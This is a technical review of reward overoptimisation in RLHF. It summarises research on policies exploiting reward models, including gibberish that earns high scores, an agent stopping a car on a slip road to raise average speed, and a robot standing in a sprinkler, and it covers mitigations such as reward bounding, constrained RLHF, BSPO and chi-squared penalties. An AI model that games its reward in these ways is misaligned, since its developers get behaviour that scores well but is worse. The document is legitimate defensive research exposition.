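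Stronger searches have since found much larger errors. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce gibberish that would score highly. The top-ranked reward model on RewardBench 2 gave this gibberish an average score of about +44, compared with +17 for GPT-5's answers and −3 for random tokens. Random sampling would almost certainly have missed such text. But the gibberish still scored only about two and a half times as high as GPT-5's answers, and the attack used no KL penalty, so it doesn't show how much KL divergence such text would require.

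In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then ran a version of the gibberish attack with a KL penalty against the same top-ranked model. The rewards developed a fatter upper tail than a normal distribution, while a second reward model's ratings of the outputs rose and then fell. This does not quite meet the theorem's condition, because a distribution can have a fatter tail than a normal one and still be light-tailed, as the exponential is, and because the theorem concerns the reference policy's answers, not those of a policy trained to attack the reward model.

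The same team deliberately made another reward model heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. As a policy trained on these scores with a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's ratings of it rose and then collapsed. The change left every ranking intact, so a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs cannot show how heavy its tail is.

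Heavy tails seem more likely where the reward comes from events in the world. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* gives the examples of financial returns and of agents that exploit a physics simulator to produce values thousands of times larger than normal. A judge that rates answers on an open-ended scale could also produce heavy-tailed rewards, if a policy can manipulate it into giving an enormous score.

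### Bounding the reward

An obvious remedy is to bound the reward. If all scores lie in an interval of width W, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to W · √(KL/2). With scores between −1 and 1, a divergence of 0.00015 allows a gain of at most 0.017, instead of the 10 in the table. The bound has to apply to each answer's score. Squashing the average reward instead makes the problem worse, because near the ceiling a policy gains more by reducing its KL divergence than by raising its average reward further, and the theorem's policies can reduce their divergence while keeping a high average reward.

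Bounding also helps in the three-answer prompt, which has no tail. Applying σ to the proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 5 gives 0.50, 0.73 and 0.99. The exploit's lead over the good answer shrinks from 4 points to 0.26, and the highest true reward achievable at any β rises from 0.54 to 0.82. The exploit still ranks first, so a small enough β still leads to it.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tried this on Gemma2-2B, a small open model. They subtracted a reference answer's score from each score and applied σ to the difference. After one pass through the data, the policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 70.8 per cent against the SFT model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. PPO on the raw scores had a win rate of 0.1 per cent. Rescaling scores to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest seen so far, gave 67.0 per cent. Clipping them to within one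 standard deviation of the mean gave 0 per cent, possibly because the ceiling rose along with the scores.

The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage over raw scores, because these runs used a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.005). In a separate test, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to steadier training. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable. The benefit was smaller with an algorithm that has no critic, and less evident on Qwen3-4B, whose training did not collapse on raw scores. Even where bounding helped, it mainly kept the policy from deteriorating after its best checkpoint and did little to improve that checkpoint.

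Bounding the reward can also introduce an error when the true reward has extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where profit is the right reward and is heavy-tailed. If the developer clips profits, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

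## Stopping where the reward ceases to be useful

Bounding the reward limits the score of any single answer. A developer can instead leave the scores unchanged and set a target for their average. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use the term "proxy point" for the value of a proxy reward beyond which further increases make the answers worse. They find this value by experiment, then train the policy to reach it and stop there. In the three-answer prompt, the true reward peaks at a β of about 1.3, where the average proxy reward, and therefore the proxy point, is about 0.73.

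A composite reward adds together several scores for different qualities of an answer. Developers usually give each score a fixed weight, and weights that suit a short training run may lead to overoptimisation in a longer one. Ending the run early doesn't solve this, because the scores stop being useful at different times.

### Turning the proxy point into a constraint

In the version that performed best, the policy stays as close as possible to the reference policy while the average of each reward rᵢ equals its proxy point θᵢ:

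minimise KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to: average of rᵢ = θᵢ for every i

Without the constraints, the solution would be the reference policy itself, so the policy moves only as far from it as needed to earn the target rewards that the constraints set.

Moskovitz and colleagues attach an adjustable weight μᵢ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint and combine everything into one expression, the Lagrangian:

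L(π, μ) = −KL(π ‖ π₀) + Σ μᵢ · (average of rᵢ − θᵢ)

Training changes the policy to raise L and the multipliers to lower it, in repeated rounds:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and each reward function scores the answers.
2. The training code adds up the rewards, weighted by their current multipliers, subtracts the charge for KL divergence, and uses PPO to update the policy.
3. Each multiplier moves in proportion to the shortfall: μᵢ ← μᵢ + step size · (θᵢ − average of rᵢ).

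The weight on a reward therefore rises when the reward is below its target and falls when it is above. In the three-answer prompt with a target of 0.73, the multiplier μ starts at 0, where the average proxy reward is only 0.404, so μ rises. The best policy's average reward is still below the target at μ = 0.5 (0.566) but above it at μ = 1 (0.997), so μ falls again and settles at about 0.77. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports the same pattern in a language model trained with a cap on harmful content, where the multiplier grew while the model exceeded the cap and shrank once it complied.

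Moskovitz and colleagues adjusted the basic algorithm by squashing the multipliers into a fixed range, because the raw values made training unstable. They also used little or no momentum, which carries earlier updates over into later ones, because with more of it a reward kept a high weight long after it had reached its target.

### Equalities, minimums and caps

They compared four ways of using the proxy points:

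| Version | What training optimises | Constraint on each average reward |
|---|---|---|
| ξ-PPO | Smallest KL divergence | Equal to its target |
| μ-PPO | Smallest KL divergence | At least its target |
| All-PPO | Largest weighted sum of rewards | At most its target |
| PPO-SAT | Smallest squared distance from the targets, with fixed weights | None |

Under an equality constraint, a reward's multiplier can become negative, so training pushes the reward back down once it passes its target. A minimum constraint stops the multiplier at zero, so a reward past its target can keep rising if training on another reward raises it, and only the KL term pulls it back. All-PPO also keeps the usual limit on KL divergence, according to the 2024 conference version of the paper.

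The three-answer prompt shows why the KL term matters, because policies that meet the same proxy-reward target can differ widely in quality. A policy that gives the good answer 73 per cent of the time and the weak one otherwise meets the target of 0.73 exactly and has a true reward of 0.73. A policy that gives the exploit 14.6 per cent of the time and the weak answer otherwise also meets the target exactly, but its true reward is about −0.15. Minimising the KL divergence among policies that meet the target selects a third policy, with a true reward of 0.54.

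PPO-SAT may also slightly favour answers that fail. One of the rewards in the experiment is either 0 or 1 for each answer, with a target of 0.48. If training applies the squared penalty to each answer separately, the penalty is 0.27 for a score of 1 but only 0.23 for a score of 0. The Lagrangian versions avoid this because they compare the target with an average score.

### The link to the KL penalty

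With one reward and a fixed μ = 1/β, the Lagrangian is the earlier KL-penalised objective divided by β, plus a constant. Its solution is therefore the same exponential tilt of the reference policy.

In the three-answer prompt, a β of 1.3, a KL budget of 0.15 and a reward target of 0.73 all give the same policy. A reward target cannot produce a better policy than a well-chosen KL penalty.

The choice does affect what the developer has to know. Unlike a KL budget, a reward target depends on the scale of the scores, and unlike β, it also depends on their zero point. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, point out that preference labels leave this zero point open, so a target of 0.73 that suits one reward model may be meaningless for another. Setting a target for the gain over the reference policy removes the dependence on the zero point.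 In either form, the target applies to the average over all prompts, so a single multiplier has to serve them all, just as a single β does. (A later section covers a method that sets a target for each prompt.)

With several rewards, the solution multiplies each reference probability by e^(μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂ + …). Fixed weights could in principle produce the same policy, but a developer would have to find them by trial and error. The constrained method finds them during training, once somebody has supplied the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that adapting the weights also helps because training with the ideal weights fixed from the start is not guaranteed to reach the right policy. This is a known difficulty with constrained problems, but it should matter less here because the KL term ensures that each set of weights has only one best policy. Any further benefit from adapting the weights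 would have to come from how training approaches that policy.

### Why the targets have to be chosen together

Rewards interact because a policy that improves on one often improves on another. For the exponential solution, a small increase δ in the second multiplier changes the average of the first reward by

δ · Cov(r₁, r₂)

where the covariance is taken over the policy's current answers. When the rewards are positively correlated, training on either one also raises the other.

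To see how this moves the proxy points, suppose that quality is s − s²/2, where s is the combined gain in two rewards, so that quality peaks at s = 1. Suppose also that training on either reward raises the other by half as much. If we train on the first reward alone, quality peaks when that reward has gained 2/3 and the other 1/3. If we train on the second alone, quality peaks when the second has gained 2/3. A policy that reaches both of these separately measured points has a combined gain of 4/3, which is past the peak.

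Moskovitz and colleagues therefore recorded both rewards throughout every run, fitted a surface to the quality scores, and used its highest point as a joint target. This point differed from the two separate proxy points and worked better as a target. They attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards, but did not test this by varying the correlation. In the example, separate targets would do even worse if the rewards were uncorrelated, since each run would peak at a gain of 1 and a policy that reached both points would be back at its starting quality. The experiment therefore supports choosing the targets jointly, whether or not correlation is the reason. The surface is a rough guide, however. It is a tenth-degree polynomial with the regions of sparse data masked out, a procedure they call purely heuristic, and none of the training runs reached its highest point.

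### The dialogue experiment

The small experiment trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation, using about 35,000 examples from DailyDialog, a collection of human dialogues. One reward was METEOR, an automatic measure of how closely the generated line's words and phrasing match the line a person wrote. The other was an intent score, equal to 1 if a classifier put both lines in the same category, such as a question, and 0 otherwise. Neither reward came from human comparisons.

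Moskovitz and colleagues used the average of six other automatic measures instead of human judgement. Three measured word overlap with the real reply, and three measured variety and length. The researchers chose these measures because overoptimising either reward would eventually lower them, not to model human preferences. The best method, ξ-PPO, still produced some poor replies. When a speaker had just failed to get into New York University, it replied "What did you do?", whereas the person in the dataset had said how sorry they were. The experiment can show whether constraints prevent a decline in the chosen score, but it provides little evidence about whether they improve conversation.

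To find the proxy points, the team trained policies on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, using five random seeds per reward. The evaluation score rose and then fell for both rewards. The team set the targets at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. For fairness, they also did ten preliminary runs each of ordinary PPO and PPO-SAT to find good weights.

Over five seeds, ξ-PPO scored slightly higher than μ-PPO, and both scored higher than the other methods. ξ-PPO's two rewards settled close to their targets, whereas μ-PPO's intent score continued past its target, which may explain the small gap. All-PPO kept its rewards below the caps but scored lower than both, apparently because its training was less stable.

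Moving the targets by 10 per cent in either direction reduced the final score of ξ-PPO. With lower targets, the score rose faster at first but levelled off too soon. Higher targets led training to give too little weight to the KL divergence and push the rewards past the point where they were useful. Quality therefore depends noticeably on an accurate target, although accuracy matters less for the three-answer prompt, where raising the target by 10 per cent, to 0.80, leaves the true reward at 0.54.

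The team also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times the 128,000 steps they had tuned them for, and ξ-PPO was more stable across three seeds. This is probably its clearest practical advantage over fixed weights, which keep pushing the policy in the same direction however long training lasts.

Ten preliminary runs take a lot of compute, so Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the targets within a single run, using the Nelder–Mead algorithm. It keeps three pairs of targets, which form a triangle on a plot of the two rewards, trains the policy towards each pair and evaluates the result. It then replaces the worst pair with its reflection on the far side of the other two, and stretches or shrinks the triangle depending on how the new pair performs. This run took 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.3 million for ten preliminary runs, and it performed well. One search stopped at a local maximum,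 while others found the best point on the fitted surface. However, the range of achievable targets was narrow, so the first triangle had a fair chance of already containing a reasonable pair. The method has not been tested with more than two rewards.

### True evaluations and unstable multipliers

Each of these methods requires repeated measurement of the true reward. The team could compute an automatic score at any time, but a developer would have to pause training and ask people to rate the answers. A developer who can do that could also stop an ordinary run when the ratings begin to fall, so the constraint adds little when there is only one reward. It is more useful when there are several rewards and no single stopping time suits them all, or when the developer can reuse the targets in later runs.

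The policy at the end of training may also still be oscillating around the solution, because even under favourable assumptions the standard guarantee covers only the averages of the policy and the multipliers over all rounds. In one run of All-PPO, the multipliers and rewards oscillated widely. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that nobody can average a large model's parameters over all rounds, and replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the policy violates the constraint. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multipliers but changes the updates so that the final policy converges too.

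These later papers mostly use constraints for a different purpose. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF as using one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Training then maximises helpfulness, with a KL penalty, while keeping average harm below a threshold. With this threshold, developers don't have to choose a fixed weighting of helpfulness against harm, but it doesn't limit how far training can exploit errors in the helpfulness score.

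### A test with a learned reward model

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the constrained method on larger models. They used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters to relabel 30,000 preference pairs, then trained proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those labels. The policy was Alpaca-7B, an open model trained to follow instructions.

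Dai and colleagues used ξ-PPO with a single reward. To set its target, they ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, noted the proxy reward at which the gold reward began to fall in each run, and chose the most cautious of these values. Training then held the proxy reward near the target, but the gold reward kept changing and the length of the answers varied unpredictably. They conclude that the proxy reward alone may not show when overoptimisation begins.

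The two policies with a proxy reward of 0.73 illustrate this problem. The exact solution would be a single policy with a single gold reward, so the continued drift in gold reward suggests that training had not converged to it. The test is also somewhat unfavourable to the original method, because with one reward there is nothing to weight, and theory predicts no improvement over a good KL penalty. Dai and colleagues also replaced the smooth limit on the multiplier with simple clipping, because their runs had fewer update steps. This experiment is still the more relevant of the two for language models trained on preferences, and the constraint did not prevent overoptimisation in it.

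### Keeping to tokens the reward model has seen

Dai and colleagues' own method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), is meant to keep the policy to answers that resemble the reward model's training data, without setting a limit on the average reward. They estimate how likely each next token would be in the training data, given the text so far, and treat a token as unsupported if the estimate is below 0.0001. An answer with any unsupported token counts as unsupported.

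They checked whether the distinction between supported and unsupported answers identifies unreliable scores. During PPO training, they paired the policy's answers with the initial model's answers to the same prompts and compared the proxy's preferences with the gold model's. In three runs, the two agreed on 72 to 76 per cent of pairs with supported answers, but only 58 to 62 per cent of pairs with unsupported ones. The share of unsupported answers grew as training continued.

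The estimate takes little compute because it comes from the reward model itself. Dai and colleagues keep the layer that predicts the next token alongside the one that outputs the score. They train the network on the preference labels and, with a small weight, on predicting the text of the answers. The resulting model is about as accurate on preference pairs as a standard reward model.

BSPO then changes PPO's critic, which normally learns from later rewards to predict the eventual reward of a partly written answer. When the latest token is unsupported, BSPO instead trains the critic to predict a fixed low value (−15 in the main experiments), lower than any real answer should score. PPO makes a token less likely when the critic's prediction drops after it, so the policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens. In the exact version of the method, an unsupported token keeps this low value even if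 the reward model would score the finished answer very highly.

BSPO adds no penalty for supported tokens. In the three-answer prompt, if the exploit contains an unsupported token, the best policy under BSPO gives the good answer every time, for a true reward of 1. The best policy under any KL penalty reaches only 0.54. But if all of the exploit's tokens are supported, nothing in BSPO prevents the policy from giving the exploit every time. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version of BSPO improves the policy until it has the highest proxy reward of any policy that uses only supported tokens. The proof doesn't show that the true reward improves.

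### Results against the other methods

Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with the constrained method, PPO without a penalty, PPO with a KL penalty, and two kinds of reward-model ensemble. Each ensemble had four reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. One kind, worst-case optimisation, uses the lowest of the four scores. The other, uncertainty-weighted optimisation, uses the average minus a multiple of the variance, so it lowers the reward when the models disagree.

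At all three proxy sizes, BSPO reached the highest gold reward, and its proxy and gold rewards both kept rising, while most of the other methods overoptimised. Across several penalty coefficients, the gold reward under a KL penalty rose only while the policy was close to its starting point, whereas BSPO kept improving at larger KL divergences. Unlike BSPO, PPO and the uncertainty-weighted ensemble lengthened their answers almost to the maximum allowed.

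The ensembles' difficulties fit with earlier evidence from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, where both methods reduced overoptimisation with PPO but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality, while a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 and produced a clearly worse policy. An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree. Models trained on the same data may all overrate the same unfamiliar answer, and then even the lowest score is too high.

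Dai and colleagues also ran a test without a gold reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model directly on an existing preference dataset and had GPT-4o compare answers from different stages of training. These are the win rates against the initial policy:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

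PPO ended below its starting point, and only BSPO kept improving. The test left out the KL penalty and the constrained method, so it does not show how BSPO compares with them outside the synthetic setup.

BSPO also still worked when the team flipped 15 per cent of the proxy's training labels, although every method then reached a lower gold reward. It won about 74 per cent of comparisons against DPO and 70 per cent against a variant of DPO with an added imitation term. Varying its fixed low value between −10 and −25 made little difference. The threshold for unsupported tokens worked well between 0.0001 and 0.000001, but at 0.001 or 0.0000001 the policy improved more slowly.

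The method checks each token separately, so an answer of 200 tokens, each with an estimated probability of 0.001, would pass even though the estimated probability of the whole answer is 10^−600. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a new prompt may have no answers that resemble the training data, and that the method assumes the reward model is accurate on the answers that do. If labellers consistently preferred long or flattering answers, those answers would consist of supported tokens, and BSPO would not stop the policy from producing more of them.

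## Penalising unusual behaviour more steeply

BSPO only divides answers into supported and unsupported ones. The KL penalty is graded, but it rises slowly. If training makes an answer 1,000 times more likely, the penalty is about 7 times the coefficient, and if it makes the answer a million times more likely, the penalty only doubles. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a penalty that grows in proportion to the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, so the million-fold increase is penalised 1,000 times as much as the thousand-fold one. They derive this penalty from a definition of a reasonable proxy reward.

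### Correlated proxies

Suppose a developer trained a policy on the negative of the true reward. The true reward would fall, but few people would call this reward hacking, because the negative was never a sensible proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of the reference policy, which they call the base policy:

r = average of [(proxy reward − its mean) / σ_proxy] · [(true reward − its mean) / σ_true]

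Here r is a correlation, not a reward, σ is a standard deviation, and all averages are over the reference policy's answers. Any proxy with r above zero qualifies, even if it differs greatly from the true reward on answers that the reference policy almost never gives.

Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns a lower true reward than the reference policy. This is narrower than overoptimisation. In the three-answer prompt, r is about 0.93. A KL penalty with β = 1 allows overoptimisation but not hacking, because the true reward has passed its peak but is still above that of the untrained reference policy. At β = 0.5, the true reward falls below the reference policy's, so hacking occurs. The definition is lenient, because a policy can lose almost all of an earlier gain in true reward without counting as hacking.

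### χ² divergence and the lower bound

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence averages the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, where the KL divergence averages its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · [π(y) / π₀(y) − 1]

A policy that always gives the good answer has a KL divergence of 0.9 and a χ² divergence of 1.5. For a policy that always gives the exploit, the figures are 6.9 and 999. The exploiting policy's divergence is therefore about 7.5 times as large under KL and over 600 times as large under χ².

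The χ² divergence also limits how much the average of any quantity can change between π₀ and π, to at most √χ² times the quantity's standard deviation under π₀. The KL divergence gives no such limit in general. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, it shrinks towards zero, while the χ² divergence of the same policies stays at about 100.

This property leads to the central theorem, a lower bound on the gain in true reward over the reference policy:

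true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √(1 − r²) · √χ²]

To prove this, Laidlaw and colleagues first standardise both rewards. The standardised proxy equals r times the standardised true reward, plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²). Training can raise the average proxy reward through either part, but the remainder can contribute at most √(1 − r²) · √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward, and dividing it by r gives the corresponding gain in standardised true reward.

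The bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.38 for the policy that always gives the good answer, and the actual gain is 0.60. For the policy that always gives the exploit, the bound allows a loss of up to 1.42, and the actual loss is 1.40.

Despite the factor 1/r, the largest gain that can be guaranteed is smaller for a poorer proxy. In standard deviations, the guaranteed gain is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, and this multiplier falls from 0.63 when r is 0.9 to 0.27 when r is 0.5.

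Dropping the constants from the bound gives an objective for training:

maximise: average proxy reward − λ · √χ², with λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²)

The penalty disappears when the correlation is perfect. As r approaches zero, λ approaches σ_proxy, and the penalty cancels any proxy gain the policy could make.

### Why the correlation is hard to know

Calculating r requires the true reward, which nobody can observe directly. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned reward's mean squared error over the reference policy's answers is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. A decent reward model should therefore qualify, but estimating its error still requires true rewards.

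A sample of human ratings can also miss the errors that matter most. The exploit has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 answers from the reference policy. If it doesn't appear, the proxy would match the true reward on every sampled answer, so the estimated correlation would be 1 and the recommended penalty would be zero.

Preference labels also don't determine the zero point of each prompt's scores, and shifting it by different amounts for different prompts changes the correlation across prompts. A developer would have to set the zero points first, for example by subtracting each prompt's average score.

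The experiments tried a range of coefficients and reported the one with the highest true reward. A developer without access to the true reward couldn't choose the coefficient this way, and the same problem arises in choosing β.

### The three-answer prompt under a χ² penalty

A plain χ² penalty, without the square root, has a simple solution. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by

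1 + (proxy reward − 0.404) / (2λ)

where 0.404 is the reference policy's average proxy reward. This holds while every factor is positive. Once λ falls below 0.202, the weak answer's probability is zero, and the good answer and the exploit share the rest by a similar linear rule.

| λ | P(weak) | P(good) | P(exploit) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.404 | 0.398 |
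| 1 | 0.479 | 0.518 | 0.003 | 0.534 | 0.515 |
| 0.3 | 0.196 | 0.795 | 0.009 | 0.839 | 0.787 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 1.050 | 0.975 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.958 | 0.042 | 1.170 | 0.915 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.202 | 1.808 | 0.596 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | −1 |

At λ = 0.3 the true reward is 0.787, compared with 0.540 for the best KL setting listed earlier. Because the exploit scores higher, its probability grows by a factor of 8.7, compared with 2.0 for the good answer, but it starts so rare that it stays below 1 per cent. Under the KL penalty these factors grow exponentially with the score, so the exploit's higher score soon outweighs its rarity.

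The χ² penalty is also less sensitive to its coefficient. The true reward peaks near λ = 0.2 and does not fall below the untrained level until λ is about 0.0067, thirty times smaller. With the KL penalty, reducing β from 1.3 to 0.83 was enough to push the true reward below that level. The χ² penalty still only delays the failure, since a small enough λ leads to the exploit every time.

The example favours the χ² penalty because the exploit is rare and the scores of ordinary answers are correct. If the reference policy gave the exploit 5 per cent of the time, and the good answer correspondingly less often, the proxy and the true reward would be negatively correlated. Any training with a moderate χ² penalty would then lower the true reward.

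The square root in the paper's own objective changes the numbers. If λ is above σ_proxy, which is 0.51 in this example, the policy doesn't change at all. At the recommended value of 0.19, the policy gives the exploit about 4 per cent of the time and never gives the weak answer, and its true reward is 0.93.

### Why matching actions is not enough

A chatbot that answers a single prompt acts once. A policy that acts repeatedly also influences the situations it will face later, and two policies with similar actions can end up in very different places. The occupancy measure describes both where a policy goes and what it does there:

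μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P(state s and action a at step t)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. A policy's average reward is the reward averaged over its occupancy measure, so the lower bound holds for any task if χ² compares occupancy measures.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the policy sets the insulin dose. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, but the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. A policy can save money by giving slightly less insulin at each step. Each dose remains close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

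Small differences between policies add up quickly over many steps. A policy with a 1 per cent chance per step of entering a bad state it cannot leave has a 63 per cent chance of entering it within 100 steps. At 2 per cent per step, the chance is 87 per cent, although the KL divergence between the two policies' actions at any one step is only about 0.004. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar example to prove that penalties on action distributions cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward. The proof covers many divergences, including KL and χ², however the developer scales them.

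For a language model that writes one answer per prompt, comparing answers and comparing occupancy measures give the same result. Even if each token counts as a separate action, the KL versions of the two comparisons agree, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partly written answer. They can differ when a model holds a conversation or uses tools, because people and programs also affect what happens next.

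### Results in five environments

The other four environments were simulations with known faults in their proxies:

- In traffic control, the true reward is based on commute time and the proxy on average speed. Without a penalty, a self-driving car learned to stop on a motorway slip road, blocking the cars behind it so that the main road flowed faster.
- In pandemic control, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out political costs.
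- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler from which every tomato looks watered.
- In the language-model test, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds at the best coefficient. The traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. For occupancy measures, the table shows the better of two versions, one comparing states alone and the other comparing states and actions.

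| Environment | No penalty | Reference policy | Actions, KL | Actions, χ² | Occupancy, KL | Occupancy, χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.62 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
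| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – | – |

The paper's summary lists 7.07 for KL in the tomato world, but its full results include a better setting, at 7.62.

The choice between actions and occupancy measures mattered more than the choice of divergence. In the glucose and pandemic tasks, penalties on actions prevented disaster but left the policy no better, or barely better, than the reference policy. Occupancy penalties achieved about 86 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the glucose task, but only about a fifth in the pandemic task. The version of the occupancy penalty also mattered. In the traffic task, comparing states alone with χ² scored −2.18, worse than comparing actions.

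In the language-model test, χ² scored slightly higher than KL, at 16.94 ± 0.07 against 16.81 ± 0.27. When GPT-4o-mini compared each trained policy with the reference policy, a supervised fine-tuned version of Pythia 1.4B, the median win rate was 52.8 per cent for χ² and 51.5 per cent for KL. The main difference was in reliability, as win rates ranged from 52.0 to 54.0 per cent across the χ² seeds, but one KL seed fell to 11.9 per cent. χ² also beat the reference policy at five of nine coefficients, spanning a factor of 100, while KL did so at only two. This fits the result for the three-answer prompt, where the χ² penalty worked across a wider range of settings.

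This test used the plain χ² penalty, without the square root used in the theory. The judge was another reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy directly on it because they found that strong optimisation against it could also lead to reward hacking.

### The cost of the discriminator

A language model can calculate the probability of its own answer, but the occupancy measure of a policy in a simulator has no simple formula. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). Each round works as follows:

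1. The policy and the reference policy both act in the environment.
2. The discriminator learns to distinguish the resulting pairs of states and actions. With ideal training, its output d equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures.
3. The training code estimates χ² as the policy's average of e^d − 1.
4. It subtracts (λ/√χ²) · (e^d − 1) from each reward and updates the policy with PPO.

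Every round therefore requires running the reference policy again and training a second network. This is practical in a simulator, but running a reference policy on real patients or roads could be slow and expensive.

The exponential also magnifies the discriminator's mistakes. The team had to clip the penalty and ignore the most extreme 1 per cent of values at each end when estimating χ². Without clipping, numerical errors stopped training. Raising or lowering the clipping limit by a factor of ten made little difference. However, clipping weakens the guarantee because it limits the penalty for the most unusual behaviour. The order of steps mattered more in the pandemic task, where training the discriminator after the policy lowered the score from −10.68 to −11.51 and made it less consistent.

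Language models don't need a discriminator, but their ratios can still be very large. If training makes each token of a 200-token answer 10 per cent more likely, the whole answer becomes about 190 million times more likely, although the log-ratio is only 19. An estimate of χ² from sampled answers can therefore depend almost entirely on a few of them.

### Dependence on the reference policy

The reference policy determines the correlation, the distance and the threshold for hacking, so a poor one weakens all three. The bound guarantees only an improvement over the reference policy, and only for policies that never do anything the reference policy would never do. If the reference policy is already close to the best possible, any policy with a positive bound is at least as close.

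The bound can also fail to guarantee any improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves on the reference policy in both proxy and true reward, yet the bound is not positive for any policy. Maximising the bound is still safe in such a task, but it gives no incentive to depart from the reference policy.

The reference policies in these experiments were reasonably good. The traffic policy imitated a standard model of human driving, the glucose policy imitated a controller tuned by the simulator's designers, and the pandemic policy imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments had used. The tomato robot's reference policy learned from the true reward and then took a random action 10 per cent of the time, so that result is weak evidence about cases where the true reward is unavailable.

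### χ² in preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the same divergence to training on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), changes one function in the DPO loss. Writing z for π(y)/π₀(y), DPO uses β · log z for each answer, and χPO uses

β · (z + log z)

The loss still compares the values of the preferred and rejected answers, but χPO also clips the difference. The added z term comes from a χ² penalty, and the logarithm comes from a KL penalty.

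The method needs both because a pure χ² penalty can reduce a probability to zero, as it did for the weak answer in the table. DPO works by recovering rewards from probabilities, and a zero would hide how bad the answer was. The KL term keeps every probability above zero. (Huang and colleagues include a factor of ½ in their definition of χ², so their β corresponds to 2λ in the earlier formula.)

If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the ideal χPO policy can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most roughly 1 + R/β, while the limit for DPO is about e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 21 for χPO and about 485 million for DPO.

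The guarantee depends on how well the preference data cover a policy. Huang and colleagues measure this by C, the average of π/π₀ over the policy's answers, which is one more than the χ² divergence defined earlier. In the three-answer prompt, C is 2.5 for always giving the good answer and 1,000 for always giving the exploit. With probability at least 1 − δ, and β chosen to suit the comparison policy, the trained policy's average true reward falls short of that policy's by no more than a constant times

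V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of preference pairs, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and V limits how much the rewards implied by those policies can differ. The trained policy can therefore do about as well as any policy that the data cover well. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst coverage among all the policies it might learn, including one that always gives the exploit.

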